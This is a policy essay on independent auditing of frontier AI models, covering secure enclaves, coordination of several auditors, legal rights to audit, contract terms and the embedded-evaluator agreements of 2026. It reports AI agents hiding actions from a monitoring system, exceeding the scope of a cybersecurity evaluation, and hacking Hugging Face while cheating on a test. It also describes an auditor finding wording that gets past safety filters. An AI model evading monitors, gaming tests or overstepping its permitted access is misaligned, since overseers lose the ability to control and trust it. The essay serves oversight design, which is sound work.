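The researchers never saw the data, so the two sides avoided an extensive legal review. A coalition can give companies common tools and a reason to take part, but Dailymotion kept its own data and veto. The answer was good news for Dailymotion, so the pilot does not show whether the company would have approved a question with a less welcome answer. The set-up had no enclave, and the researchers had to trust that the dataset was complete and accurate.

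Owners of closed models could likewise adopt common tools and add enclaves. The result would still be a collection of company portals unless the owners also agreed to common rules on who may refuse a test.

### What software can coordinate

Under any of these frameworks, a programme with many auditors needs a coordinator. This could be a public body, a lead auditor or a small office that the auditors set up together. Software in and around the enclave can handle much of the routine work.

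| Task | What software can do | What people have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | Check credentials and end access on a set date | Whom to trust, and which conflicts of interest matter |
| Division of areas | Accept only programs approved for that audit | Which risks to cover, and who is good at what |
| Overlap | Run one auditor's method on another's secret questions | Whether two methods really differ |
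| Machine time | Enforce bookings, quotas and limits on exports | Who goes first in an emergency |
| Results | Attach hashes and reject incomplete reports | What the results mean |
| Flaws | Record dates and control who can read each entry | How serious a flaw is, and whether two reports describe the same one |
| Disagreement | Flag gaps too large to be chance | Which interpretation to believe |
| Changes to the model | Mark results from an earlier version | Whether the change matters |

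A simple approval rule might let a program run if the auditor's credential is valid, two of three named reviewers have signed the program's hash, and the auditor has export allowance left. The software will apply this rule equally to a famous institute and an unknown graduate student, but it cannot check whether the reviewers read the code.

### Admitting auditors and dividing the risks

Brundage and colleagues suggest a basic qualification for all auditors, with endorsements for specialities such as biosecurity. People without the qualification could still take limited roles, which would open the work to academics. Hurel and colleagues add security checks on the auditor's staff and systems. Companies worry that evaluators working on their premises could carry secrets to rivals, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

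It would be better to base the strictness of vetting on what a person can take away, because vetting everyone to the same standard would keep most independent researchers out. Someone who receives only a percentage from the enclave needs much less vetting than someone who reads the model's answers about pathogens or works in the company's offices. Rejected applicants should get reasons and be able to appeal to someone other than the company.

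After admitting auditors, the coordinator has to divide the risks among them. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named five outside organisations that had tested its models: the American and British institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. Auditors who choose their own areas will tend to pick those where they are already strong, so a risk without a specialist may go untested. The coordinator should publish a list of the risks that shows who is testing each one and which have no auditor.

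The most serious risks should each get at least two auditors who use different methods. This leaves fewer auditors for other risks, so a programme with six auditors can do this for perhaps two. The coordinator also has to preserve some of the freedom that open weights give, for example by letting every auditor spend part of their machine time on any question they like, even outside their area.

### Sharing scarce machines

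A very large model may need a machine with eight or more graphics processors, and a programme may have only one or two such machines. Queues get long well before the machines are fully busy. In a standard model of a single machine, where jobs arrive at random and vary widely in length:

average wait = u / (1 − u) × average job length

Here u is the share of time the machine is in use. If it is busy half the time, the average wait equals the length of one average job. If it is busy 90 per cent of the time, the wait is nine times as long. For jobs that average ten hours, the wait rises from ten hours to nearly four days, a large part of a short audit.

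Auditors can avoid much of this by booking slots in advance. Each should get a guaranteed number of hours, because a first-come rule favours large organisations with programs ready to run. The coordinator should hold back some time for breakdowns and checking unexpected findings. If the company hosts the machines, the booking record should be public so that the company cannot quietly delay an auditor it dislikes.

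### A common format and a register of flaws

Readers can compare auditors only if their reports contain the same kinds of information. Brundage and colleagues ask for the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions, the reasoning and any recommendations. They also want each report to list what the auditor left out and why, including cases where the company denied access. An enclave can add the hashes of the model, the test and the result. Auditors should also register their main questions and pass marks before they see any results, so they can't choose whichever measure gives the most striking result.

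Flaws need a separate register, since auditors find them throughout an audit and the company may fix them before the report appears. CNA's article describes a pilot review in which METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents in the summer of 2026. They found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified the fixes. The register should therefore distinguish fixes the company has reported from fixes an auditor has confirmed.

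The register would be valuable to attackers, so only people who need an entry should be able to see it until the company has had time to respond. Reading each other's findings may also lead auditors to search in the same place. The coordinator can reduce this by hiding entries until each auditor has finished a first round of tests.

Emergencies should override the seal. OpenAI says the UK institute told it on 3 August 2026 that models had exceeded the permitted scope of a cybersecurity evaluation that began on 25 July. OpenAI has since called for clearer rules on whom to notify after such incidents. In a shared programme, the coordinator should have to warn the company and every other auditor of that model within hours, and someone on duty must have the authority to stop a test.

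### When auditors disagree or the model changes

Brundage and colleagues suggest arbitration for disputes between a company and its auditor. Two auditors who disagree need a different procedure, because a compromise would lose information. If one thinks a model is dangerous and the other thinks it is safe, "moderately dangerous" may be a conclusion neither believes.

The coordinator should first confirm from the hashes that both tested the same version with the same settings. The next step is to check whether chance could explain the gap. If one auditor's model answers a share p₁ of n₁ questions correctly and the other's a share p₂ of n₂:

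z = |p₁ − p₂| / √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

With a few hundred questions on each side, chance produces a z above 2 only about one time in twenty. If z is above 2, the enclave can run each auditor's method on the other's questions without showing either auditor the other's test. This separates disagreements over questions from those over methods. Any remaining disagreement is about what the results mean, and the report should give both views with reasons.

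Audit results also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues propose live certification, in which a certificate lists the conditions it depends on and is no longer valid when one of them changes. They suggest annual or twice-yearly reviews of slow-changing matters such as governance, a new review after events such as a release, and constant automatic monitoring of the model's behaviour. They admit that nobody has agreed how large a change should trigger a new audit. A hash can't settle this, because it shows that something changed but not how much.

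A practical rule would be to repeat the old tests on each new version and start a full audit only if a score changes by more than an agreed amount. Because repeated scores can reveal the questions, the company should see only "within limits" or "needs review".

### Six auditors and one new model

Suppose a company offers a new model for audit four weeks before its planned release. It has two suitable machines in a neutral data centre and has put its safety filters inside the enclaves along with the weights. An independent coordinator runs the programme. All the figures here are invented.

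Six auditors, A to F, already hold the basic qualification. In the week before the audit, the coordinator checks for conflicts of interest. One of E's staff recently left a job at the company being audited, so she may analyse data but cannot lead the work. The company objects to B, which also audits a competitor. The coordinator rejects the objection because B will receive only scores, from which the competitor could learn very little.

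| Auditor | Area | Method |
|---|---|---|
| A | Biological weapons | 500 secret questions, after retraining the model |
| B | Biological weapons | 500 different secret questions, without retraining |
| C | Cyberattacks | Attempts by the model to break into a practice network |
| D | Cyberattacks | A search for flaws in old software |
| E | Covert behaviour | Classifiers trained on activations |
| F | Safety filters | Attempts to get past them |

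On days 1 and 2, everyone checks the attestations and runs the same 100 shared questions to confirm that the machines work. Testing lasts from day 3 to day 21. Two machines running for 19 days provide 912 machine-hours. Each auditor gets 120, of which 20 are for any question they choose, and the coordinator keeps the remaining 192 in reserve.

On day 9, F finds a wording that gets past the filter for weapons questions and enters it in the register. C reproduces the result the next day. The company changes the filter on day 13. The hash of the weights stays the same, so results from tests of the weights alone remain valid, but F's results no longer describe the current product. F uses reserve hours to test the new filter. The original wording now fails, but a variation works, so the register lists the flaw as open.

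On day 18, the software flags a gap between A's and B's results. The model answered 58 per cent of A's questions correctly and 34 per cent of B's, which gives a z-score of about 7.8. Before the audit, the company promised to delay release if the model scored above 50 per cent. The coordinator has the enclave run both methods on both sets of questions.

| | A's questions | B's questions |
|---|---|---|
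| Without retraining | 33% | 34% |
| After retraining | 58% | 55% |

The two sets of questions are about equally hard, so the gap comes from retraining. A and B accept all four figures but draw different conclusions. B points out that customers cannot retrain the model. A replies that persistent customers may find other ways to bring out the same knowledge, and that someone who stole the weights could retrain the model. The company didn't specify in its promise which score would count.

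The auditors spend the last week writing a joint statement, which they publish on day 28. All six sign the findings, including the four scores, the unresolved flaw in the filter and the fact that only one auditor examined covert behaviour. Five also sign the conclusion that the model, as customers will receive it, is below the company's limit for biological risk. Auditor A dissents: "Retraining took the model above the limit, and the company should delay release until it has stronger protection against misuse and theft."

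The statement reports that the two auditors who tested the model's knowledge of biology agree on the scores but disagree about which score should decide the release. Describing this as a vote of five to one would be misleading, because C, D, E and F did not test that knowledge.

Two months after release, the company updates the weights. The log marks the six audits as results for an earlier version, and A and B send their encrypted questions to the enclave again. The model's score on B's questions, measured without retraining, has risen from 34 to 47 per cent. That is still below the limit, but the auditors had agreed to review any change of more than five points. The coordinator opens a new audit of biological risks and asks the company to say in advance whether the score after retraining will count.

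## Legal rights to audit and legal protection for both sides

In the example of the six auditors, the company offered its model voluntarily. The law determines whether a real company may refuse an audit. An auditor also needs to know how much access she will have, who chooses her, and whether anyone may publish her findings.

| Instrument | Must the owner admit an auditor? | Depth of access | Who chooses the auditor | Publication |
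|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Yes, if the European Commission requests access | The model, through an API or other technical means, and source code | The Commission | Evaluators have a duty of confidentiality and no right to publish |
| EU Code of Practice | Only if the owner has signed, and with exceptions | "Appropriate" access before release; specified versions of the model after it | The company | After release, evaluators may publish; the company can normally delay them by up to 30 business days |
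| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Materials needed to check compliance; no express right to test the model | The company | The company publishes a summary and a redacted report |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | Left to the contract | The company, from registered auditors once the registry opens | SB 813 sets no rule for audit reports |
| New York RAISE Act | No | No audit required | No audit required | No audit required |
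| White House accord | No legal duty, but six companies have promised to use one | Not fixed | The company | The auditor reports to a committee of the company's board |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 (a precedent) | Yes, for the largest online platforms and search engines | Data, under conditions the regulator sets | Researchers apply and a regulator vets them | Researchers must publish their results free of charge |

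Only the AI Act lets an outsider access a closed model against its owner's wishes, and only the Commission can use that power. Illinois requires companies to hire auditors, but mainly to check whether the companies have followed their own rules.

### The EU's power to evaluate a model

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Article 92 lets its AI Office evaluate a model to check whether a company has complied with the Act when the company's documents don't settle the question. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, which is a danger serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Act presumes that a model could pose such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

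The Commission can request access through an API or other suitable technical means, and can ask for source code. The Act doesn't mention enclaves, but one could plausibly count as a suitable means. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can also act on what it finds. Under Article 93, it can ask a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the EU market, and it can fine a company that doesn't comply. This partly addresses a concern of Miranda Bogen, who runs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology. According to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), she thinks outside testers cannot change what companies do unless other tools back them up.

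Independent auditors cannot invoke Article 92 themselves. The Commission decides which models to examine and what to look for. It can appoint outside experts, who must be independent of every AI provider and keep what they learn confidential. A researcher who suspects a problem could take it to the Act's scientific panel, which can send the AI Office a formal alert. The office would then decide whether to investigate.

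### What companies promise under the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice describes one way for companies to meet the Act's requirements. Signing is voluntary, and Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign. Signatories agree to have independent outsiders evaluate a model's systemic risks before release. A company can skip this step if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if the company searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty.

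The Code calls for "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues point out that this could mean current best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and that the Code doesn't specify what any of these involves. They defined their access levels to fill that gap.

The Code is much more specific about testing after release. Signatories agree to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They also agree to publish their criteria for choosing evaluators, and not to train on the evaluators' prompts without permission. The exception for models that are similarly safe or safer applies here too. These terms would suit a programme with many auditors, but each company still decides how many evaluators are enough and which ones to admit.

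### Illinois: a compulsory audit of compliance

Illinois has the first American law to require independent audits of leading AI developers. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the bill passed the state House 110 to 0. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies this duty to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with these duties and whether its internal controls work.

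The law entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary" for this work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. It doesn't specify whether a running model counts as material. Suppose a company promises in its framework to delay any model that scores above 50 per cent on a biology test, then reports a score of 45. An auditor can confirm from the test records that the company wrote down 45, but she would have to repeat the test to tell whether that score was right. She could argue that access to the model is therefore reasonably necessary. The company could reply that the law requires an audit of its compliance and that its records are enough for that.

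The company can also set security rules for the auditor. It may forbid her to take notes or to copy or remove documents, and require her to do all her reading on its premises. The rules must serve a listed purpose, such as protecting trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, but a company could still use them to make a thorough audit very slow.

The company has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. The law gives the auditor no separate right to publish.

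The penalties are small for companies of this size. Only the attorney general can sue under the law, seeking up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum for a first violation would be 0.005 per cent of revenue, while a 3 per cent fine under the AI Act would be $600 million.

Illinois may eventually accept a federal audit in place of its own. Its emergency management agency can designate a federal law with equivalent requirements, and a company that complies with that law then meets the state's requirements. Congress has several candidates to consider. The draft Great American AI Act would have the federal government license the organisations that audit large developers (DLA Piper, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI supports, would place outside evaluators inside companies. As of November 2026, Congress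 had not passed any of the bipartisan proposals on frontier AI (Tam, *United States*).

### California, New York and the White House accord

California has focused on the auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. The first, SB 813, requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must also have procedures for suspending those that misrepresent their work, neglect their own cybersecurity or fail to manage conflicts of interest. But under the law's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), nobody has to undergo an audit to develop or sell an AI system.

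The second bill, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029. According to CalMatters' digest of the bill, only registered auditors may sell or carry out a "covered" audit after that date, and anyone may report a registered auditor for misconduct. Whether independent researchers must register may depend on what "covered" means. Under SB 813, a covered audit checks controls that a company needs in order to comply with state law, and an AI auditor is someone who does this on behalf of a third party. If AB 1405 uses the same definitions, an academic who tests a chatbot for her own research would not have to register.

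Virginia is at an earlier stage. A state law directs a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system, which legislators could consider in 2027, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, does not require audits. The act also lacks the whistleblower protections that Illinois and California provide, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

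The leading companies have promised more than most of these laws require. Executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack other systems.
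2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks it as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from both and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The accord creates no new legal duties and lets each company choose its own auditor and tests. It has still had some effect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI linking its November agreements with outside assessors to its commitments under the accord. A company will keep such a promise only as long as it finds doing so worthwhile, though the accord leaves room for turning its measures into law.

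### A precedent for compelled access

The EU's Digital Services Act shows how outside researchers could have a right of access that doesn't depend on a company's goodwill. Under Article 40, a researcher who wants to study systemic risks on a very large platform applies to the regulator in the EU country where the platform is based. She must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding and show that she can keep the data secure. If the regulator approves her, it orders the platform to provide the data. She must then make her results available to the public for free.

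The platform has 15 days to object, and can do so only by showing that it doesn't have the data or that access would create a serious weakness in its security or in the protection of confidential information such as trade secrets. It must then propose another way to give the researcher what she needs, and the regulator decides. A similar rule for AI models would let an owner respond to a request for weights by offering an enclave, but wouldn't let it refuse altogether.

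The route for vetted researchers has a short record because it opened only on 29 October 2025, after the Commission adopted detailed rules for it. Those rules allow platforms to provide sensitive data through a secure processing environment, a controlled system in which researchers can analyse data without taking it away.

The same article includes a simpler right, to access data already public on a platform, and this right has a longer record. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made such access too burdensome. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. That was the first fine under the law, more than two years after the law began to apply to X. If companies resisted requests for public posts for that long, auditors should expect at least as much resistance over the internals of a model. A right of access to closed models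 would need deadlines and a regulator willing to enforce them.

### What auditors need protection from

If a researcher with an ordinary account tests a chatbot's filters by asking it thousands of questions about nerve agents, she probably breaks the terms of service. The company could close her account, sue her for breach of contract or accuse her of breaking computer-misuse law. Closing the account is the easiest of these and would end her research immediately.

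American computer-misuse law poses less risk to auditors than it used to. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, which makes it harder to treat a breach of terms of service as a crime. Since 2022, the Justice Department has also told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. But that policy doesn't prevent companies from suing, and because it concerns security flaws, it might not cover a study of whether a chatbot favours one political party.

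A safe harbour is a promise that someone who follows certain rules will not face legal action or lose access. Speakers at a 2024 workshop reported by Freedom to Tinker called for safe harbours for AI evaluators. One of them, the Google DeepMind researcher Nicholas Carlini, contrasted AI with ordinary security testing, which has established rules for whom to tell about a flaw and when. A tester who finds a flaw in a model may not know whether to tell the developer or the many companies that have built products on it.

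The EU's Code of Practice now contains a safe harbour of this kind. Signatories agree not to retaliate, by legal or technical means, against outside evaluators for testing a released model or publishing what they find. To qualify, evaluators must not deliberately:

- disrupt the service without permission
- misuse users' confidential data
- use their access in ways that seriously endanger public safety
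- use their findings to threaten anyone

They also have to follow the company's procedure for disclosing flaws, which can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. This is a good model for other countries. Its main weakness is that it protects evaluators a company has admitted, so it may not cover a researcher with an ordinary account.

Auditors who work inside a company also need protection when they report wrongdoing. In Illinois, a developer may not use a contract to stop a "covered employee" from warning the authorities about a catastrophic risk, or punish one who does. The California Legislature has also barred contracts that silence covered employees, and Wilson Sonsini notes that these employees can sue over retaliation and recover their lawyers' fees. But the Illinois law defines a covered employee as one responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents,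 so an outside auditor who does similar work may have no protection under this part of the law.

Two other laws partly fill the gap. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people, including contractors and consultants, who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. It doesn't cover disclosure to the press, or disclosure of a danger that involves no suspected violation. The EU's whistleblower directive protects contractors and the firms they work for, lists early cancellation of a contract as retaliation, and covers breaches of the AI Act. It also allows disclosure to the public in some circumstances, such as when danger is imminent or the authorities have failed to act.

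A confidentiality clause can still do a lot of harm within these limits. METR's early agreements gave it no right to share its findings with outsiders, and a finding can matter to the public without being evidence of a crime. An auditor should therefore insist that the contract list what is secret and treat everything else as open.

### What owners need protection from

A model owner's first concern is that its secrets might lose legal protection. American and European law both define a trade secret as information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Showing a secret to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement doesn't end that protection, but publishing it does, even by accident. An owner that shares secrets with 50 auditors has to supervise all 50 agreements, because lax handling could later help a competitor argue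 that the owner hadn't taken reasonable steps.

Secrets can also leak from governments, so Illinois exempts unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers from its freedom of information law if state officials obtain them. The AI Act requires everyone involved in enforcing it to protect trade secrets and source code.

Auditors who work for several companies will remember what they learned at each, and no law can prevent that. Charnock and colleagues suggest engagement letters and rules of engagement that limit each person to what the task requires. These limits work better than banning auditors from working for competitors, which would leave very few experienced auditors available.

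Liability for a leak is harder to settle because the possible loss far exceeds the auditor's resources. If a small non-profit lost a copy of a model that cost $1 billion to train, a court could award damages many times its annual budget, and the owner would still recover very little. Unlimited liability would mainly discourage small auditors from taking part. It makes more sense for the auditor to carry insurance up to a fixed limit and face unlimited liability only for deliberate theft.

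Owners and the public both have an interest in keeping dangerous details out of an audit report. The Financial Express column *Question mark over AI giants' audits* suggests that an independent reviewer with security expertise could decide what to withhold. The public version would still include the auditor's conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and a note of any serious disagreement. This would help stop owners from using safety as an excuse to hide embarrassing findings, but the parties would still have to settle the wider dispute over editorial control separately.

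The law may not require anyone to report an alarming audit result. In Illinois, companies must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but not during an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour. This exception is sensible because otherwise every successful test for deception would trigger a report. But it also means the authorities might learn of the most worrying result an auditor could get only if the contract requires someone to report it.

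Audits that cross borders are also subject to export controls and data protection law. In January 2025 the US government introduced export controls on the weights of the most capable closed models, then announced in May that it would withdraw them. Similar controls could return while an audit is under way. Under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, so keeping the machine in the country doesn't always avoid the controls. Training data may also contain personal information that European law restricts companies from sending abroad.

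The Gemini pilot avoided most of these problems because Singapore's institute never had access to the weights. An auditor who needs activations or training data would raise harder questions, and the parties should settle them before anyone uploads a file.

### What an enclave changes in law

An enclave weakens one of the main objections to compulsory access, that an audit would expose trade secrets. Under a rule like Article 40, an owner would have to explain why access was too dangerous even if the auditor got no copy of the weights. The owner might still have a good argument, for example if the auditor wanted raw activations or the firmware had a known flaw. The dispute would then be about particular outputs and machines, which a regulator can judge more easily than a general claim that everything is secret.

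Using an enclave should also help an owner show that it took reasonable steps to protect its secrets. The owner can point to encrypted memory, approved code and a limit on what could leave the enclave. A court might be less convinced if the owner had approved the export of an architecture or a training method without reading the code.

The enclave's records can also serve as evidence. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general described as a series of incidents showing loss of control, according to ITPro. A court hearing such a case may need to know what the company had tested and what it knew at the time. A signed log could show that a specific version of a model failed a given test on 3 March, and that nobody had altered the record since.

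American federal courts already have rules that fit such records. Rule 902 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a qualified person certify in writing that an electronic system produces accurate results, or that a copied file matches the original, as shown by its hash. The party presenting the record then usually doesn't need to call a witness to prove the record is genuine. The other side can still challenge the certificate, the quality of the test or its relevance to the case.

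SB 813 makes an audit that followed the state's standards relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm from AI. An owner could use a clean result to show that it had been careful, and an injured person could reply that the audit didn't test for the danger that caused the harm. Under EU rules for products put on the market after 9 December 2026, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence to someone claiming compensation, while protecting trade secrets. An enclave would be one way to let the claimant's expert test the model.

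This may make some companies more reluctant to take part, because a signed record of a failed test is hard to explain away. A company that expects bad results has a reason to prefer an informal test that leaves no log.

The most useful legal change would be to give a regulator the power to approve independent auditors' requests, because an enclave cannot force a company to admit an auditor. An enclave would be the normal method of access, and there would be a short list of grounds for objection.

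### The terms of a contract for one enclave audit

Until such a law exists, most auditors will depend on a contract. The table gives terms that would protect both sides in a single audit. The numbers are suggestions, some borrowed from the Code and the Illinois law.

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Model | The owner provides hashes of the weights, filters and instructions, and lists any difference from what customers receive |
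| Machine | The contract names the host, the building, the chips and the oldest acceptable firmware; each side verifies the attestation for itself |
| Approval of code | The owner has five working days to object, on listed security grounds and with reasons; an independent reviewer settles disputes |
| Permission | The owner authorises everything the approved code does, waives conflicting terms of service, and will not sue or suspend accounts over good-faith work |
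| Exports | The contract lists the kinds of result that may leave, their total size and who receives them |
| Test questions | The owner will not try to reconstruct the questions or train on them |
| Owner's secrets | The auditor will not try to reconstruct the weights or architecture, and the owner keeps its rights in both |
| Confidentiality | The duty covers listed items for a fixed period, and never prevents reports to regulators, courts or lawyers |
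| Publication | The auditor may publish 30 business days after giving the owner her findings |
| Hazardous findings | A named reviewer decides which technical details to withhold; the public version states that something is missing and why |
| Urgent findings | The auditor tells the owner and a named authority within 24 hours if lives are in danger, and within 72 hours for other serious findings |
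| Leaks | Each side is liable for the systems and people it controls, up to an insured limit; the limit doesn't apply to deliberate theft |
| Borders | The contract names the countries where machines and staff may be, the governing law, and who obtains any export licence |
| Records | The owner keeps an encrypted copy of the model, and the host keeps the logs, for as long as the model is on sale plus five years |
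| Failed checks | Both sides preserve the evidence and let a named expert investigate before either alleges cheating |
| Early stop | Whoever switches off the enclave must give written reasons within two days, and the other side may publish them |

The clause on permission matters most to the auditor's legal safety. When the owner signs the hash of the auditor's program, the signature can serve as written authorisation for that exact program, and any change needs a new signature. The owner would then find it hard to claim later that the auditor exceeded her access, but the auditor has no protection for anything she does outside the approved code.

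The early-stop clause deals with the host's power to switch off the enclave, which a contract can't take away. Suing for breach would take longer than most audits last, but the auditor can immediately use her right to publish the reasons for the stop. The company would then have to defend its explanation in public, which would be easier after a genuine emergency than if it had stopped the audit because the results looked bad.

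The clause on records should name later auditors among those who can enforce it. Otherwise the owner and the first auditor could agree to delete the model, and nobody else would have the right to object. With that right, a second auditor could repeat the test on the same model a year later, even if the first had lost interest or gone out of business.

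## Paying auditors, keeping them independent and publishing what they find

An auditor with a contractual right to publish may still hesitate to use it if the company decides whether she gets another audit. Anthropic and OpenAI spent the autumn of 2026 negotiating with outside evaluators over access, money and publication. Those talks concerned embedded evaluators, who work inside a company, but auditors who use enclaves also need the company's consent and so face much the same pressures.

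### The pledges of September 2026

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators and give them access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. According to Reuters, Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence".

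Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. The business group aims to get more companies to use Anthropic's tools, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), and neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

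They have a good case. If Faculty found a fault serious enough to delay a model, Accenture would have less to sell to its clients. Anthropic also pays Faculty directly. According to CNBC (2026), Anthropic wrote on its blog that no settled system existed for funding independent evaluation and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

### Who may edit the findings

Despite the promise of editorial independence, as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks cited by Reuters that month. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals. The measures discussed included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

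Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

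A company that must approve an audit report before publication can block conclusions it dislikes. Letting the company only redact confidential information keeps the conclusions in the report, but it can still remove most of the evidence if it decides what counts as confidential. The facts that show how dangerous a model is, such as how its developers trained it, are often the ones competitors most want to know.

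METR and Redwood Research had already experienced some of this when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. Mother Jones notes that there was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

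OpenAI redacted non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators also changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, though they said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They acknowledged that their judgment was also influenced by the concern that, if the report made the experience too unpleasant for OpenAI, developers might not invite outsiders in after the next serious incident. METR took no payment for this work, so the pressure came entirely from its need for future access.

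OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers while evaluators were negotiating with the company over access. According to thezvi, the three had been closely involved with the Hugging Face report. OpenAI said they had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to working with outsiders.

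Nobody outside the company can tell from these statements which account is right. Either way, the dismissals may discourage employees from talking to auditors, who could then learn very little even with a generous contract. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their phones for messages to outsiders.

### What the companies agreed in October and November

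Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October that six METR employees had laptops, office space and access to internal systems. It compared them to the inspectors regulators place permanently in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison slightly overstates METR's independence, because a bank cannot choose or dismiss its inspectors.

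Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge in public. METR, in the third, has similar publication rights and much deeper access. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, started in the first tier.

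OpenAI followed on 16 November with its agreements with four assessors. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with two of them.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Selected models, OpenAI's alignment tests and their results |
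| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to treat METR like colleagues | Approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else | Approved researchers |
| Publication | No veto; METR may publicly question redactions | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not just because it is unfavourable | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

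The fourth assessor, Goodfire, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find and fix faults. That may be useful, but it is closer to consulting than auditing. According to a report that thezvi cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down.

OpenAI's terms give assessors much less access than employees have. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

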